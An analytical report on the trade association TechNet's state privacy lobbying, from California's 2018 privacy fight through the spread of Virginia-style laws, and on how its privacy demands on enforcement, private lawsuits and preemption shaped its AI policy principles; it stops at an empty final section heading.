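# TechNet's state privacy law campaigns and their influence on its AI lobbying

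## What TechNet is and how it answered California's privacy law, 2018 to 2020

TechNet is a trade association that lobbies Congress and all fifty state legislatures for American technology companies, from start-ups to the largest firms in the industry. TechNet's *Our Founders* lists the venture capitalist John Doerr and John Chambers, the former head of the network-equipment maker Cisco, as founders. Google and Facebook were members when the privacy fights began. AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined later, according to TechNet's *Member Announcements*. TechNet says it now represents over 100 companies. Growing firms join for support in policy debates and help fighting bills they dislike, according to Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024).

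TechNet does much of its work outside Washington. Its *Our Story* lists offices in seven state capitals, including Sacramento. Eight regional directors and a deputy run the state programme, with outside lobbyists on contract in the states that matter most. This team worked on 808 bills in 2025, and TechNet's *State Policy Agenda* puts its success rate at 87 percent. That figure may overstate the team's influence, because most bills in most legislatures fail regardless of who opposes them, so a group that often opposes bills will often get the outcome it wants.

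To lobby a legislature, a trade association's staff typically track new bills, warn member companies about the ones that affect them and settle on a position. They then write to the committee that will hear the bill, testify there and propose new wording, usually alongside other associations. In January 2026, for example, TechNet (2026) led a coalition letter on AB 883, a California bill about data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information. The signatories opposed the bill "unless it is amended" to allow no lawsuits by individuals and more than five days to carry out a deletion request. A legislator who accepts such changes can hope to end the signatories' opposition.

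Lawsuits by individuals are a recurring subject of these letters. A *private right of action* lets individuals sue a company for breaking a law. Lawyers can often combine such claims into a class action, a single case on behalf of everyone affected, so that modest sums per person add up to a large total. TechNet prefers *attorney-general-only enforcement*, under which only the state's attorney general, its chief law officer, may bring a case. In testimony to Oregon legislators in 2023, TechNet argued that private suits invite frivolous claims and inconsistent results, and that companies not facing such suits could spend the money on compliance. A *right to cure* further limits enforcement by giving a company time, after it is notified of a violation, to fix the problem and avoid a penalty.

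The industry calls state laws that differ from one another a *patchwork*. It wants federal law to override them, which is called *preemption*. Linda Moore, TechNet's president, has said that a national privacy law without preemption would merely be "the 51st law", according to TechNet's *At Capitol Hill Event, United for Privacy Re-Launches to Push Congress*.

### The initiative and the bargain over AB 375

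California lets citizens put a proposed law to the voters if they collect enough signatures. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, set out to do this with a privacy law. He later told a US Senate committee that the research took eighteen months from January 2016, and that a draft went to the state attorney general in September 2017. That month TechNet was already fighting a narrower privacy bill in the Legislature, Assembly member Ed Chau's AB 375, which then covered only internet service providers. TechNet is named on the California Chamber of Commerce's letter opposing the bill (CalChamber, 2017). The bill stalled, but it returned nine months later with very different contents.

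Mactaggart's initiative would have let consumers stop companies from selling their data, and it defined personal information broadly enough to include location, biometrics and browsing history. It also included broad rights to sue. *SB 561 (Jackson)* (2019), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis of a later bill, reprints the clause on lawsuits. Any violation would have counted as an injury, so consumers could have sued without showing a loss of money or property. Damages would have been $1,000 per violation, or between $1,000 and $3,000 for a knowing and wilful one, and more if the actual harm was greater.

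TechNet helped lead the campaign against it. Andrea Deveau, its lobbyist in Sacramento, was one of three heads of the Committee to Protect California Jobs (2018), with counterparts from the Chamber and the Internet Association, another industry group. In their statement of 3 May 2018, they argued that a "California-only" scheme made no sense for a global network, and that trial lawyers would be the real winners because they could sue without proving that anyone had been harmed. TechNet kept using both arguments for years.

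By late June the initiative was about to qualify for the November ballot, and legislators offered to pass a compromise, under the old number AB 375, if Mactaggart withdrew it. Fang (2018), in *Google and Facebook Are Quietly Fighting California's Privacy Rights Initiative, Emails Reveal*, published messages from the days that followed. They show Deveau running the industry's side in emails to lobbyists from Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Comcast and AT&T. On the Sunday before the vote, Deveau sent them a list of the changes that lobbyists still wanted in AB 375. They wanted to change the definition of personal information and the conditions for consumer lawsuits. They also wanted to keep arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and to drop the opt-out button that companies would have to show on their homepages. In case the talks failed, Deveau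 told the group to "assume that we are going to the ballot" and to find out how much their companies would pay.

Facebook gave $200,000 to a Chamber account for defeating the initiative before publicly dropping its opposition in April, and Google, AT&T, Microsoft, Amazon and Verizon each gave six-figure sums. TechNet is not among the donors that Fang named, but it coordinated the opposition and represented it in public. No technology company sent anyone to speak at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 26 June, while Deveau and other trade-group lobbyists registered their disapproval.

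At that hearing, Sarah Boot of the Chamber said, "Although AB 375 is deeply flawed, the privacy initiative is even worse," and Deveau agreed on TechNet's behalf. In a letter of 27 June, which TechNet signed, the business coalition also opposed AB 375 but preferred it to the initiative. On 28 June the Legislature passed the bill, Governor Jerry Brown signed it, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative. AB 375 became the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA).

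Lobbyists preferred a bill they opposed to the ballot initiative partly because a campaign before the voters might have cost more than $100 million. The larger reason was that the bill would be easier to amend later. The Legislature can amend its own statutes by an ordinary majority in any session, but California's constitution restricts what it may do to a law that voters have passed. Two weeks after the signing, CalChamber (2018) told its members that the new law could change before it took effect in January 2020, while changes to the initiative would have needed another popular vote. Lobbyists therefore had eighteen months to try to win back some of what they had lost in the Legislature.

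AB 375 was also milder on enforcement, letting consumers sue only after certain data breaches and leaving everything else to the attorney general. The conditions for lawsuits were on Deveau's list, but that alone doesn't show that TechNet won the change, because Mactaggart's side was bargaining too and got something for its concessions. In an August letter to the bill's authors, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2018), privacy groups recalled that the bill gave consumers a stronger right than the initiative did to see the specific data a company held on them. They thought this was perhaps the most important factor in persuading the initiative's sponsors to withdraw it.

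### What the two texts would have cost a company

The table compares the initiative's damages with what a company could owe under the two routes in the CCPA, as it stood in 2019, if its breach or violation affected 100,000 people once each.

| Route | Who sues, and over what | Sum per person | Total for 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 initiative | Any affected consumer, over any violation | $1,000 to $3,000 | $100 million to $300 million |
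| CCPA, private suit | A consumer whose data was stolen or exposed through poor security | $100 to $750 | $10 million to $75 million |
| CCPA, civil penalty | The attorney general, over any violation | Up to $2,500 | Up to $250 million |

The last figure is a theoretical maximum, which assumes that each person counts as one violation and that a court imposes the full penalty. For intentional violations the limit was $7,500, which would bring the total to $750 million. In theory, then, the attorney general's penalties could cost a company about as much as private suits under the initiative, so the dispute must have been as much about who could sue, and when, as about the sums. The initiative would have let any of the 100,000 people sue. An attorney general has a small staff and many other laws to enforce, and under the CCPA also had to notify a company and give it 30 days to fix the problem.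 A company that did so owed nothing.

If the company had instead ignored 100,000 requests to delete data but suffered no breach, private damages under the CCPA would have been zero.

### A law "far from perfect"

When the law was enacted, Moore of TechNet called it "far from perfect", attributing that view to the law's own authors, and asked for eighteen months of joint work to improve it. Moore also gave legislators elsewhere a reason to wait, saying that policymakers around the country should understand that California's work was "far from finished". They were the important audience for TechNet, which lobbies in fifty states, because other states were likely to copy the first law of its kind.

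On 6 August, the Chamber, TechNet and several dozen other associations sent their list of improvements to Senator Bill Dodd, whose bill SB 1121 was meant to fix drafting errors. The list, *Business Community Requests to Be Included in AB 375 Clean-Up Legislation* (2018), contained nearly twenty pages of replacement text. The signatories asked for a one-year grace period after the attorney general finished writing regulations, and for an immediate ban on city and county privacy rules. They also wanted "consumer" to exclude employees, and "personal information" to cover only data that a company could reasonably link to a particular person.

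In a request that bears on AI, the signatories of that letter asked for inferences about a person, such as a guess at their preferences or abilities, to be removed from the definition of personal information. They wrote that these inferences could come from "proprietary algorithms and other AI processes", and that a right to see the inferences might let outsiders reverse-engineer the tools.

They asked for wording that gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce everything except the breach provisions. They described this amendment as already agreed, so its later appearance in the statute is weak evidence that their request changed the law. Their other requests were more contentious. A week later, consumer and civil-liberties groups replied that most of the requests were substantive changes presented as technical ones, though they conceded a few points, including that the breach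 clause probably contained a mistake about encrypted data. After SB 1121 passed, privacy groups writing with the Consumer Federation of America said it made technical fixes, added "a whole host of exceptions" and fine-tuned the right to sue. They expected industry to step up its efforts to weaken the law as 2020 approached.

### SB 561 and the right to sue

In February 2019, however, Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson introduced a major bill to strengthen the CCPA, SB 561, at the request of Xavier Becerra, the attorney general who would have to enforce the law. The bill would have let consumers sue over any violation. It would also have ended the 30 days companies had to fix a violation before the attorney general could act, and replaced their right to ask the attorney general for a legal opinion with published guidance for everyone.

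According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's account, Becerra argued first that it was unfair for the state to give people rights and then deny them the means to defend them. He also argued that without private suits to share the burden, his office would need far more staff. The right to cure drew the sharpest criticism. A company that knew it could fix a violation after being caught might decide that ignoring the law was cheaper than obeying it, because detection was so unlikely. An honest competitor that had paid for compliance from the start would then be worse off.

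IAB's *Joint Ad Trade Letter to Senator Hannah Beth Jackson re SB 561* (2019), sent by advertising groups, gives the fullest statement of the case against the bill. TechNet did not sign it. The advertisers objected that people could sue without having suffered any harm, and noted that California voters had already limited suits under the state's unfair competition law in 2004 to people who had lost money or property. They feared that many private cases would produce readings of the law that conflicted with the attorney general's, just when companies needed one consistent reading. They also thought that the right to cure made companies fix problems quickly, and that without it, a company facing large fines over an unclear provision would go to court instead.

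On the last point, the two sides made opposite predictions about the same incentive, and neither could cite any experience with the CCPA because it was not yet in force. Becerra's argument seems stronger for deliberate violations, since a company can plan on getting a warning first. The advertisers' argument seems stronger for honest mistakes under a new and badly drafted law. The bill was also a little milder than its opponents suggested, because it removed the right to cure only in cases brought by the attorney general. A consumer would still have had to give a company 30 days' notice.

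Some opponents also complained that SB 561 broke the 2018 deal. The committee's analysis answered that one legislature cannot bind the next, and that the withdrawn initiative had contained a far broader right to sue than the bill did. The first point is legally sound, but the second somewhat helps the opponents, because that broader right was part of what the initiative's sponsors gave up in the deal.

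The committee's list of opponents includes TechNet and 58 other organisations, including banks, hospitals, car dealers and plumbing manufacturers. The bill had seven supporters, counting Becerra. It still passed the committee by six votes to two on 9 April and went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills will cost the state. That committee moved it to the "suspense file", where expensive bills wait until the budget is clearer, as Kelley Drye's *California Senate Ends Suspense on Privacy Private Right of Action* (2019) explains. On 16 May the committee declined to release it. The history in LegiScan's *CA SB561* contains no roll call for that decision. The bill formally expired in February 2020.

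Critics blamed pressure from big technology companies, as in ACLU of Northern California's *California Legislature Caves to Big Tech Pressure Again and Undermines Consumer Privacy*. They may be right, but the bill had 59 opponents and the decision was made without a recorded vote, so it doesn't show how much any one opponent contributed.

### From amendments to a warning for other states

The industry's own amendments did better than they first seemed to. In August 2019, *Tech lobby can’t win changes in CA online privacy law* (Reed, 2019) reported almost no success. Two months later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed five bills. The changes listed in Hunton's *California Governor Signs CCPA Amendments into Law* (2019) include a one-year exemption for much employee and business-contact data, a temporary version of something the coalition had asked for in its August 2018 letter.

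Courtney Jensen, TechNet's director for California, said in a statement that the year's amendments improved the law but that it still fell short, and that the need for Congress to avoid a patchwork of state laws "has never been clearer". TechNet also publicised Jensen's argument that a study for the attorney general's office proved compliance would cost billions and hurt small firms most.

By November, TechNet was using the figures in New York. In *Protecting Consumer Data and Privacy on Online Platforms* (2019), TechNet's testimony to that state's legislators, Christina Fisher quoted an estimate of $467 million to $16.5 billion over ten years and called it a warning to lawmakers. The top of that range is about 35 times the bottom, so it is a weak basis for a warning. Fisher also cited a report that Europe's privacy regulation was holding back AI there, and asked New York to leave privacy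 to the federal government. TechNet began offering states a model law to pass instead only after Virginia passed a privacy law in 2021.

### Proposition 24

Mactaggart had concluded that the Legislature would weaken the CCPA if left alone with industry lobbyists, so he proposed a second ballot initiative, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), and this time he did not plan to trade it for a bill. At a legislative hearing on 12 June 2020, TechNet was one of several groups that raised serious concerns about the initiative without taking an official position (Murphy, 2020, *Business groups criticize California privacy ballot initiative*). Their speakers complained that companies had only just rebuilt their systems for the CCPA, that its final regulations were not yet in force, and that the initiative would restrict what the Legislature could do.

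There seems to be no public record of TechNet taking a side after that. It did not sign the Association of National Advertisers' *Joint Industry Letter in Opposition to CPRA*, though NetChoice, another technology trade group, did. The reason is unknown, but opposing privacy before the voters was unattractive, and the measure was not a simple contest between industry and consumers. The ACLU and other advocates opposed it as a gift to technology companies, according to Stoller (2020), in *MacTaggart Pushes CCPA Initiative With Former Allies Against Him*.

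Voters passed it as Proposition 24 in November 2020, with 56.23 percent in favour. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)* describes its changes to enforcement. The measure abolished the 30-day period in which companies could fix violations before a penalty, as SB 561 would have done, and applied the $7,500 maximum penalty to violations involving children under 16. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, so the attorney general was no longer the only public enforcer. The agency received a five-member board, at least $10 million a year and the power to investigate companies, impose penalties and write regulations. It later used its power to write regulations to make rules on automated decisions.

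The CPRA also took away much of what had made AB 375 the less bad option for TechNet in 2018. Legislators could still amend the privacy law, but only to further its purpose of protecting privacy, which largely ruled out passing a law first and softening it later. The industry did keep the limits on private lawsuits. Consumers could still sue only over data breaches, for up to $750 each or their actual losses, although the breaches now included thefts of login details.

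## The Virginia law as the model for other states since 2021

In 2021 Virginia became the second state, after California, to pass a *comprehensive privacy law*, which gives consumers general rights over the personal data held by businesses in most sectors. Governor Ralph Northam signed it on 2 March, according to Inside Privacy's *Virginia Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Law*. TechNet had spent three years trying to amend California's law and warning other states against it, and Virginia's law gave it an alternative to recommend.

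### What the Virginia act provides

The Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act took effect in January 2023. It applies to companies that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Virginians a year, or at least 25,000 if they earn more than half their gross revenue from selling data. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act* (2026) explains that consumers can see, correct and delete the data a company holds on them, and take a copy elsewhere. The company has 45 days to answer a request and must offer an appeal if it refuses.

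The act relies on opt-out for most uses of data, so a company may go ahead until the consumer objects. Consumers can object to targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling that feeds into decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts such things as a person's health, reliability or economic situation. However, a company needs consent before processing sensitive data, which includes health diagnoses, race, religion, sexual orientation, immigration status, biometric identifiers, precise location and anything about a child under 13.

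Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies have a 30-day right to cure, as they did under California's original law. After 30 days, a company can face a penalty of up to $7,500 for each violation it has not fixed.

The table compares the act with California's law as amended by the CPRA. Much of the detail comes from *The State of Privacy* (2026), a comparison of 21 state laws by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes private lawsuits over privacy.

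| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any with high enough revenue, or that handle or sell enough data | Only those that handle or sell enough data |
| Employees' data | Included | Excluded |
| "Sale" of data | Exchange for money or anything else of value | Exchange for money |
| Sensitive data | Company may use it until the consumer objects | Company needs consent first |
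| Browser signal refusing all sales | Companies must honour it | No such duty |
| Enforcers | Attorney general and a privacy agency | Attorney general |
| 30-day right to cure | At the enforcers' discretion | Guaranteed |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $2,500, or $7,500 if intentional or involving children | Up to $7,500 |
| Private lawsuits | After certain data breaches | None |

Virginia's narrower definition of "sale" gives people less control over their data than California's does. Suppose a news site gives an advertising company its readers' browsing records in exchange for free audience statistics. California treats this as a sale, which readers can refuse, but Virginia doesn't, because no money changed hands. Virginians could still refuse to have the records used for targeted adverts, but they couldn't stop the site from passing them on for other purposes.

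Virginia's act is stricter than California's about sensitive data, and its maximum penalty for an unintentional violation is three times as high, but the guaranteed right to cure makes that penalty easy to avoid. The act also included from the start several provisions that TechNet's coalition had asked California for in August 2018. It excludes employees, covers only data that can reasonably be linked to an identifiable person, and allows only the attorney general to enforce it.

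### Who wrote it

The bill's chief sponsor, state senator Dave Marsden, says that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft, according to *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022), an investigation for the news site The Markup. Marsden conceded that the arrangement might look self-serving but defended it, saying that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything". He said privacy groups had been asleep while the bill went through. The groups replied that they could not keep up with a campaign in so many states at once.

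Inside Privacy traces the act's structure to the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that had repeatedly failed in Washington state, so Amazon's lobbyist did not invent it. Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland write in *Laboratories of Capture*, a critical report for the campaign group Issue One, that Microsoft led the lobbying for the Washington bill in 2019. One of Microsoft's policy directors marked up the final draft and crossed out sections.

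TechNet does not appear in these accounts of Virginia. Zeng and colleagues name Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the US Chamber of Commerce as the lobbyists there. Other trade associations publicly welcomed the act, including BSA (2021), which represents business software companies and called it a "valuable new model for privacy legislation". Amazon's membership in TechNet does not make its draft TechNet's work. TechNet is on record recommending Virginia's law in other states.

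### Taking the model to other states

Feathers and Ng reviewed hearing testimony, written comments and lobbying records from all 31 states that had considered consumer privacy bills since 2021. TechNet had testified or sent comments in at least ten of them, more than any other organisation. In Vermont, it urged legislators to learn from "more recent experiences in states like Virginia" instead of following California.

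The reporters also counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that worked in those states for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TechNet or the State Privacy and Security Coalition (SPSC), a lobbying group that TechNet belongs to. They thought this was probably an undercount because several states lacked up-to-date records. But it could also overstate lobbying on privacy. Many states don't make lobbyists disclose which bills they work on, so the reporters counted anyone who represented the seven organizations while a privacy bill was pending, and some of them may have worked only on other bills. The figure for TechNet is more reliable because it is based on what TechNet submitted about privacy bills. Neither figure measures influence, which Feathers and Ng said was impossible to quantify.

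Google said that sponsoring a group didn't mean endorsing its whole agenda. David Edmonson, who runs TechNet's state programme, said that new laws should give consumers "strong safeguards" while leaving the industry room to innovate.

Zeng and colleagues report that TechNet opposed a Connecticut bill that died in committee in 2021, and that in January 2022 it testified against an Alaska bill with stronger enforcement than Virginia's. They also report that at a Utah hearing that February, TechNet's representative spoke for no more than 30 seconds, to agree with the SPSC lobbyist who had helped write the bill, which became one of the weakest privacy laws in the country.

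By 2024 TechNet had changed the laws it used as examples. Gilrein (2024), its director for the Northeast, wrote to a Vermont committee about a new bill, H.121. He cited the laws of Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware as models and did not mention Virginia. Those three laws add protections to Virginia's but keep its basic structure. Gilrein's main complaint was that H.121 lacked *interoperability*, TechNet's term for state laws being similar enough that one compliance programme can satisfy them all. He called the parts that differed from other states' laws "outlier provisions".

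Gilrein persuasively objected to the bill's definition of a consumer as anyone in Vermont at a given time, because a company could comply only by constantly tracking people's location. His case against private lawsuits was weaker. He cited the 300 to 400 suits filed each year under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which shows that people used the law but not how many of the claims were frivolous. He also cited two studies concluding that the suits had crippled businesses and done little for consumers. One came from a law firm and the other from Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group backed by Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta.

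Governor Phil Scott vetoed H.121, which included a limited private right of action, and the legislature failed to override the veto, according to FPF's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. In June 2026 Scott signed a different bill that closely resembles Connecticut's law. It allows no private suits and, until mid-2029, gives companies 60 days to fix violations, according to LaCasse's *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*. EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026) says that EPIC, a privacy group, and Consumer Reports had asked legislators to reject the bill and wait for a stronger one. Vermont ended up with much of what Gilrein had asked for two years earlier, though that doesn't show that TechNet's letter caused it.

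### New Jersey and the attorney general's powers

New Jersey's case shows in more detail what TechNet meant by enforcement. The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield* (2024) reports that state senator Raj Mukherji wrote a privacy bill while the industry pushed to use Connecticut's law as the template. Late in the process, TechNet emailed several legislators asking them to delay the bill.

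In the email, which The Record obtained, TechNet objected to the "threat of litigation for private rights of action" and to language about consumers opting in to targeted advertising. The bill also let the attorney general's office write the rules for the universal opt-out, a browser or device setting that lets users tell every website at once not to sell their data. TechNet's remaining complaint was that such "broad authority" would be disruptive.

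TechNet wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer but not a strong one, which is hard to square with its usual argument. In Vermont, Gilrein wrote that sole enforcement by the attorney general would hold companies to the law and direct litigation at "true bad actors". But an attorney general who cannot write rules has no way to specify in advance what counts as a valid opt-out signal, and has to wait for a company to ignore a signal and then argue in court about what the statute meant.

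TechNet might answer that rules written separately in each state would create the differences it is trying to prevent. Edmonson told The Record that the group lobbies on these bills to "promote interoperability and consistency from state to state". Inconsistent rules are a real concern for a company operating nationally, but the same objection would apply to almost any power a state gave its regulator.

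In its 2025 report *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws*, the racial-justice group Color of Change argues, as Becerra did for SB 561, that attorneys general need private suits to share the work of enforcement. ITIF expects many such suits to be baseless, and replies that a right to cure already frees regulators to go after companies that ignore the law. But regulators need the staff and powers to find those companies, and TechNet was trying to limit the regulator's powers in New Jersey.

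Mukherji said that dozens of lobbyists repeated the same points at the last minute, often word for word, and that some callers opposed the bill without knowing why. The governor signed it in January 2024. According to ITIF, the law lets the attorney general make rules and sets penalties of up to $10,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones. Individuals cannot sue under the law.

### Montana and Maryland

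Advocates and legislators told The Record that the industry offered Connecticut's and Delaware's laws to Democratic states and Virginia's and Utah's to Republican ones. If the industry wanted consistency, it should have recommended the same law everywhere. Utah's law, the weakest of the four, doesn't require consent for sensitive data or let people correct mistakes in their records.

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, wanted his state to adopt Connecticut's privacy law. He said tech companies agreed and then tried to weaken his bill to bring it closer to Utah's. Someone then sent him testimony in which a tech lobbyist had asked Maryland to adopt the Connecticut law unchanged. Zolnikov asked why that law was good enough for Maryland but needed fixing in Montana. Zeng and colleagues identify the lobbyist who took both positions as Andrew Kingman of the SPSC. TechNet is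 a member of that coalition, but neither source says TechNet itself offered the two states different models. Montana passed a version of the bill that Zolnikov had largely defended.

In Maryland, Delegate Sara Love started from Delaware's law and strengthened it. She told The Record that lobbyists wanted "a straight-up Delaware model" because uniform laws were easier for business. Love found this convincing at first, but then considered that the same companies already adjusted their systems to European rules. She also complained that TechNet, NetChoice and the SPSC all represented largely the same companies before legislators, which made the opposition look broader than it was. Maryland's 2024 law still went well beyond Delaware's. It limits companies to collecting the data they need to provide what a customer requests, and it bans the sale of sensitive data.

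Color of Change concludes from such episodes that the industry created the patchwork it complains about. This is partly right, because offering Utah's law to one state and Connecticut's to another does create differences. But some of the biggest differences, such as Maryland's limits on data collection, exist because legislators rejected the industry's text. Color of Change also counts 17 "industry-drafted" state laws, which seems to be every comprehensive law of the time except California's and Maryland's, leaving aside Florida's narrow one. If so, the count includes New Jersey's law, which TechNet tried to delay. Most of the 17 follow a structure the industry favoured, but that does not show that the industry drafted them.

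### United for Privacy and the $1 trillion estimate

TechNet lobbied the states for similar laws while asking Congress to replace them with a national one. Its campaign for the national law, United for Privacy, began in 2022 and relaunched at the Capitol in 2023. The campaign's economic argument is that a patchwork of state laws could cost the country more than $1 trillion over ten years.

The trillion-dollar figure comes from a projection that ITIF published in 2022. ITIF estimated that state privacy laws would cost businesses outside the states that passed them $98 billion to $112 billion a year, then added up ten years. Small businesses would bear $20 billion to $23 billion of the annual cost. The Vermont Chamber of Commerce's *Vermont Chamber Continues to Raise Concerns That Data Privacy Bill Would Have Significant Ramifications for Small Businesses* quoted that figure during Vermont's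 debate. The trillion is a forecast of what would happen if Congress did nothing and state laws kept spreading, not a measure of what companies have spent.

The cost also depends on how much the laws differ. A company that has built a system to handle deletion requests in Virginia can use most of it in Kentucky. Law-firm commentary in Byte Back (2026) says the states are converging on a common framework that makes compliance more predictable, and ITIF itself now finds more significant agreement among the laws than disagreement. If TechNet succeeds in making state laws more alike, a patchwork should cost less, which weakens this argument for preemption.

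Congress came closest in 2022, when the American Data Privacy and Protection Act cleared a House committee. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, would have overridden most comprehensive state laws, with exceptions for other kinds of state law, and would have let individuals sue over many violations. Both the exceptions and the right to sue conflicted with TechNet's demands. Moore wanted full preemption, and a month before the draft appeared, Gilrein warned Vermont that private suits would only serve "a cottage industry of class action firms".

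Both bills failed. Zeng and colleagues blame disputes over enforcement, preemption and individual rights, which they say industry lobbying made worse, but they don't isolate TechNet's part. They expect weak state laws to become the template for a federal one. ITIF's advice to Congress gives them some support. After comparing the state laws, ITIF recommends a federal law much like Virginia's, with no private right of action, a guaranteed right to cure and no universal opt-out. Unlike Virginia's act, the federal law would not limit how much data companies may collect.

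### State laws in late 2026

No state passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2025, according to FPF's *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). The failure of industry-written bills that year was weak evidence that legislators were pushing back, though Zeng and colleagues took it as a clear sign. No other kind of comprehensive bill passed that year either, and in 2026 Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont all enacted laws, bringing the total to 23 by the count in Jones (2026), *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*. Byte Back counts 24 because it includes Florida's law, which applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

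States have moved away from the Virginia model on some points. Louisiana's new law defines "sale" more broadly, to include exchanges for things other than money, according to Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026). Only ten of the 21 laws that ITIF compared guarantee a right to cure, and in five of the others that right has expired. Virginia itself has banned the sale of precise location data, as Bloomberg Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* (2026) reports.

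State privacy laws have changed little on private lawsuits. California is still the only state whose comprehensive law allows them, and only over data breaches. Massachusetts may go further. Its House voted 146 to 0 in June 2026 for a bill that would let individuals sue in some cases, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November.

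## How the privacy demands passed into TechNet's AI policy

TechNet's lobbyists work from its *State Policy Principles*, a list of what the association supports and opposes in state legislatures. TechNet revises it each year with its member companies. The table compares the privacy and AI chapters of the 2026 edition, published in December 2025, and uses earlier editions to show when each AI demand first appeared.

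| | Privacy chapter | AI chapter | In the AI principles since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity and definitions | "Uniform set of standards", building on laws other states have passed | No "patchwork"; definitions that match existing laws and industry standards | December 2022 or earlier; detailed advice on definitions from January 2025 |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | "Relevant state agencies" | December 2022 or earlier |
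| Private suits | None | None | December 2022 or earlier |
| Right to cure | Yes | Yes, plus "rebuttable presumptions" and "affirmative defenses" | December 2023; presumptions and defences from January 2025 |
| Damages | "Tied to actual harms" | Only for "actual demonstrated harms" | December 2023 |
| Safe harbours and recognised standards | A defence for companies that follow NIST's privacy framework | Safe harbours for companies that evaluate their systems; reliance on NIST and ISO standards | Standards, December 2022 or earlier; safe harbours, December 2023 |
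| Federal preemption | A federal law that "expressly preempts state laws" | A federal framework that brings "uniformity", with no mention of preemption | December 2023 |

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has taken certain steps. An affirmative defence works similarly, but the company has to prove that it qualifies after someone accuses it. Under a rebuttable presumption, a court assumes something, such as that the company took reasonable care, until the other side disproves it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that publishes voluntary guidance on managing risks, and ISO is an international standards body.

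The chapters are most alike on lawsuits and penalties. Enforcement by "relevant state agencies" would let an insurance regulator police insurers' use of AI, which fits TechNet's preference that states rely on existing law. It could also put one company under several agencies, although TechNet argues in its chapter on children that "a single regulator" leads to better compliance.

In the privacy chapter, TechNet refers legislators to state laws that it says already protect more than 100 million Americans. It names no model statute for AI, and instead asks states to use their existing consumer and civil-rights laws, set up task forces with "robust industry participation", and let companies certify their own compliance wherever possible. TechNet may have had no AI law it wanted to recommend. The first broad state AI law was Colorado's, which TechNet has called an "untested framework".

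TechNet also asks for more protection from liability in AI law than in privacy law. It says states should not hold *developers*, the companies that build AI systems, or *deployers*, the companies that use them on people, liable for "unknown, unintended, or unforeseen" circumstances arising from the systems' use. Few companies intend their systems to cause harm, so a law that followed this wording literally would excuse almost every accident.

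### When TechNet added each demand

TechNet's *2023 State Policy Principles* (2022) already contained most of its privacy demands, including enforcement by the attorney general, a right to cure, damages tied to actual harm and no private suits. It covered AI in only a dozen bullet points, in a chapter on new technologies. There, TechNet wanted state agencies to enforce any AI rules and opposed private suits, but it did not yet ask for a right to cure or a limit on damages. No 2021 or 2022 edition seems to be available, so the demands may predate the 2023 edition.

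TechNet's *2024 State Policy Principles* (2023) had a separate chapter on AI, which included the right to cure and the limit on damages. Both had been in the privacy chapter for at least a year. The sentence about federal law is clearer evidence that TechNet copied from its privacy policy. In 2022, TechNet wanted a federal privacy standard that would encourage innovation, protect consumers and treat Americans uniformly "regardless of where they live". In 2023, it asked for a federal AI framework in nearly the same words.

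Other AI demands probably came from outside TechNet's privacy policy. TechNet was already recommending safe harbours for cybersecurity in 2022, but its privacy chapter recommended none when the AI chapter added them. The privacy chapter gained its NIST defence only in December 2025, three years after TechNet first cited NIST's AI framework, so on this point the privacy chapter followed the AI policy. The preference for existing law matches a general rule in the 2022 chapter on new technologies that new regulation should be "limited to gaps in existing coverage".

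The two chapters also changed separately. In its *2025 State Policy Principles* (2025), TechNet began asking for express preemption in the privacy chapter and called enforcement by the attorney general "the appropriate mechanism", where it had previously said "preferred". It added task forces, presumptions and defences to the AI chapter but kept the phrase "relevant state agencies".

### Privacy law before AI law

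The most direct link between the two policies is the first principle in the AI chapter: "Comprehensive, interoperable data privacy laws should precede AI regulations." TechNet added it to the state principles in December 2023. Two months earlier, TechNet's *Federal AI Policy Framework* (2023) had called a federal privacy law "an essential component" of national AI policy. TechNet argued that such a law would show developers what they could be liable for when handling large datasets and would help people trust AI.

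There is a reasonable case for passing a privacy law before regulating AI. AI companies train and run many systems on personal data, so a state that regulates AI first has to settle questions about consent and sensitive data, and may settle them differently in a later privacy law. Moore told a Senate committee before a hearing in July 2024 that many of the AI issues before Congress were "fundamentally questions of data policy", according to TechNet. Some state legislators partly agree. In IAPP's open letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, a group of them wrote that strong consumer privacy laws should be the basis of state AI policy. But they were arguing for passing AI laws soon, while TechNet's principle gives a state without a privacy law a reason to wait.

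TechNet also wanted a particular kind of privacy law. In the same statement, Moore rejected the American Privacy Rights Act because it allowed private lawsuits and left gaps in its preemption of state laws. A legislature that followed all of TechNet's advice would therefore pass an industry-friendly privacy law before regulating AI.

### How much AI a privacy law covers

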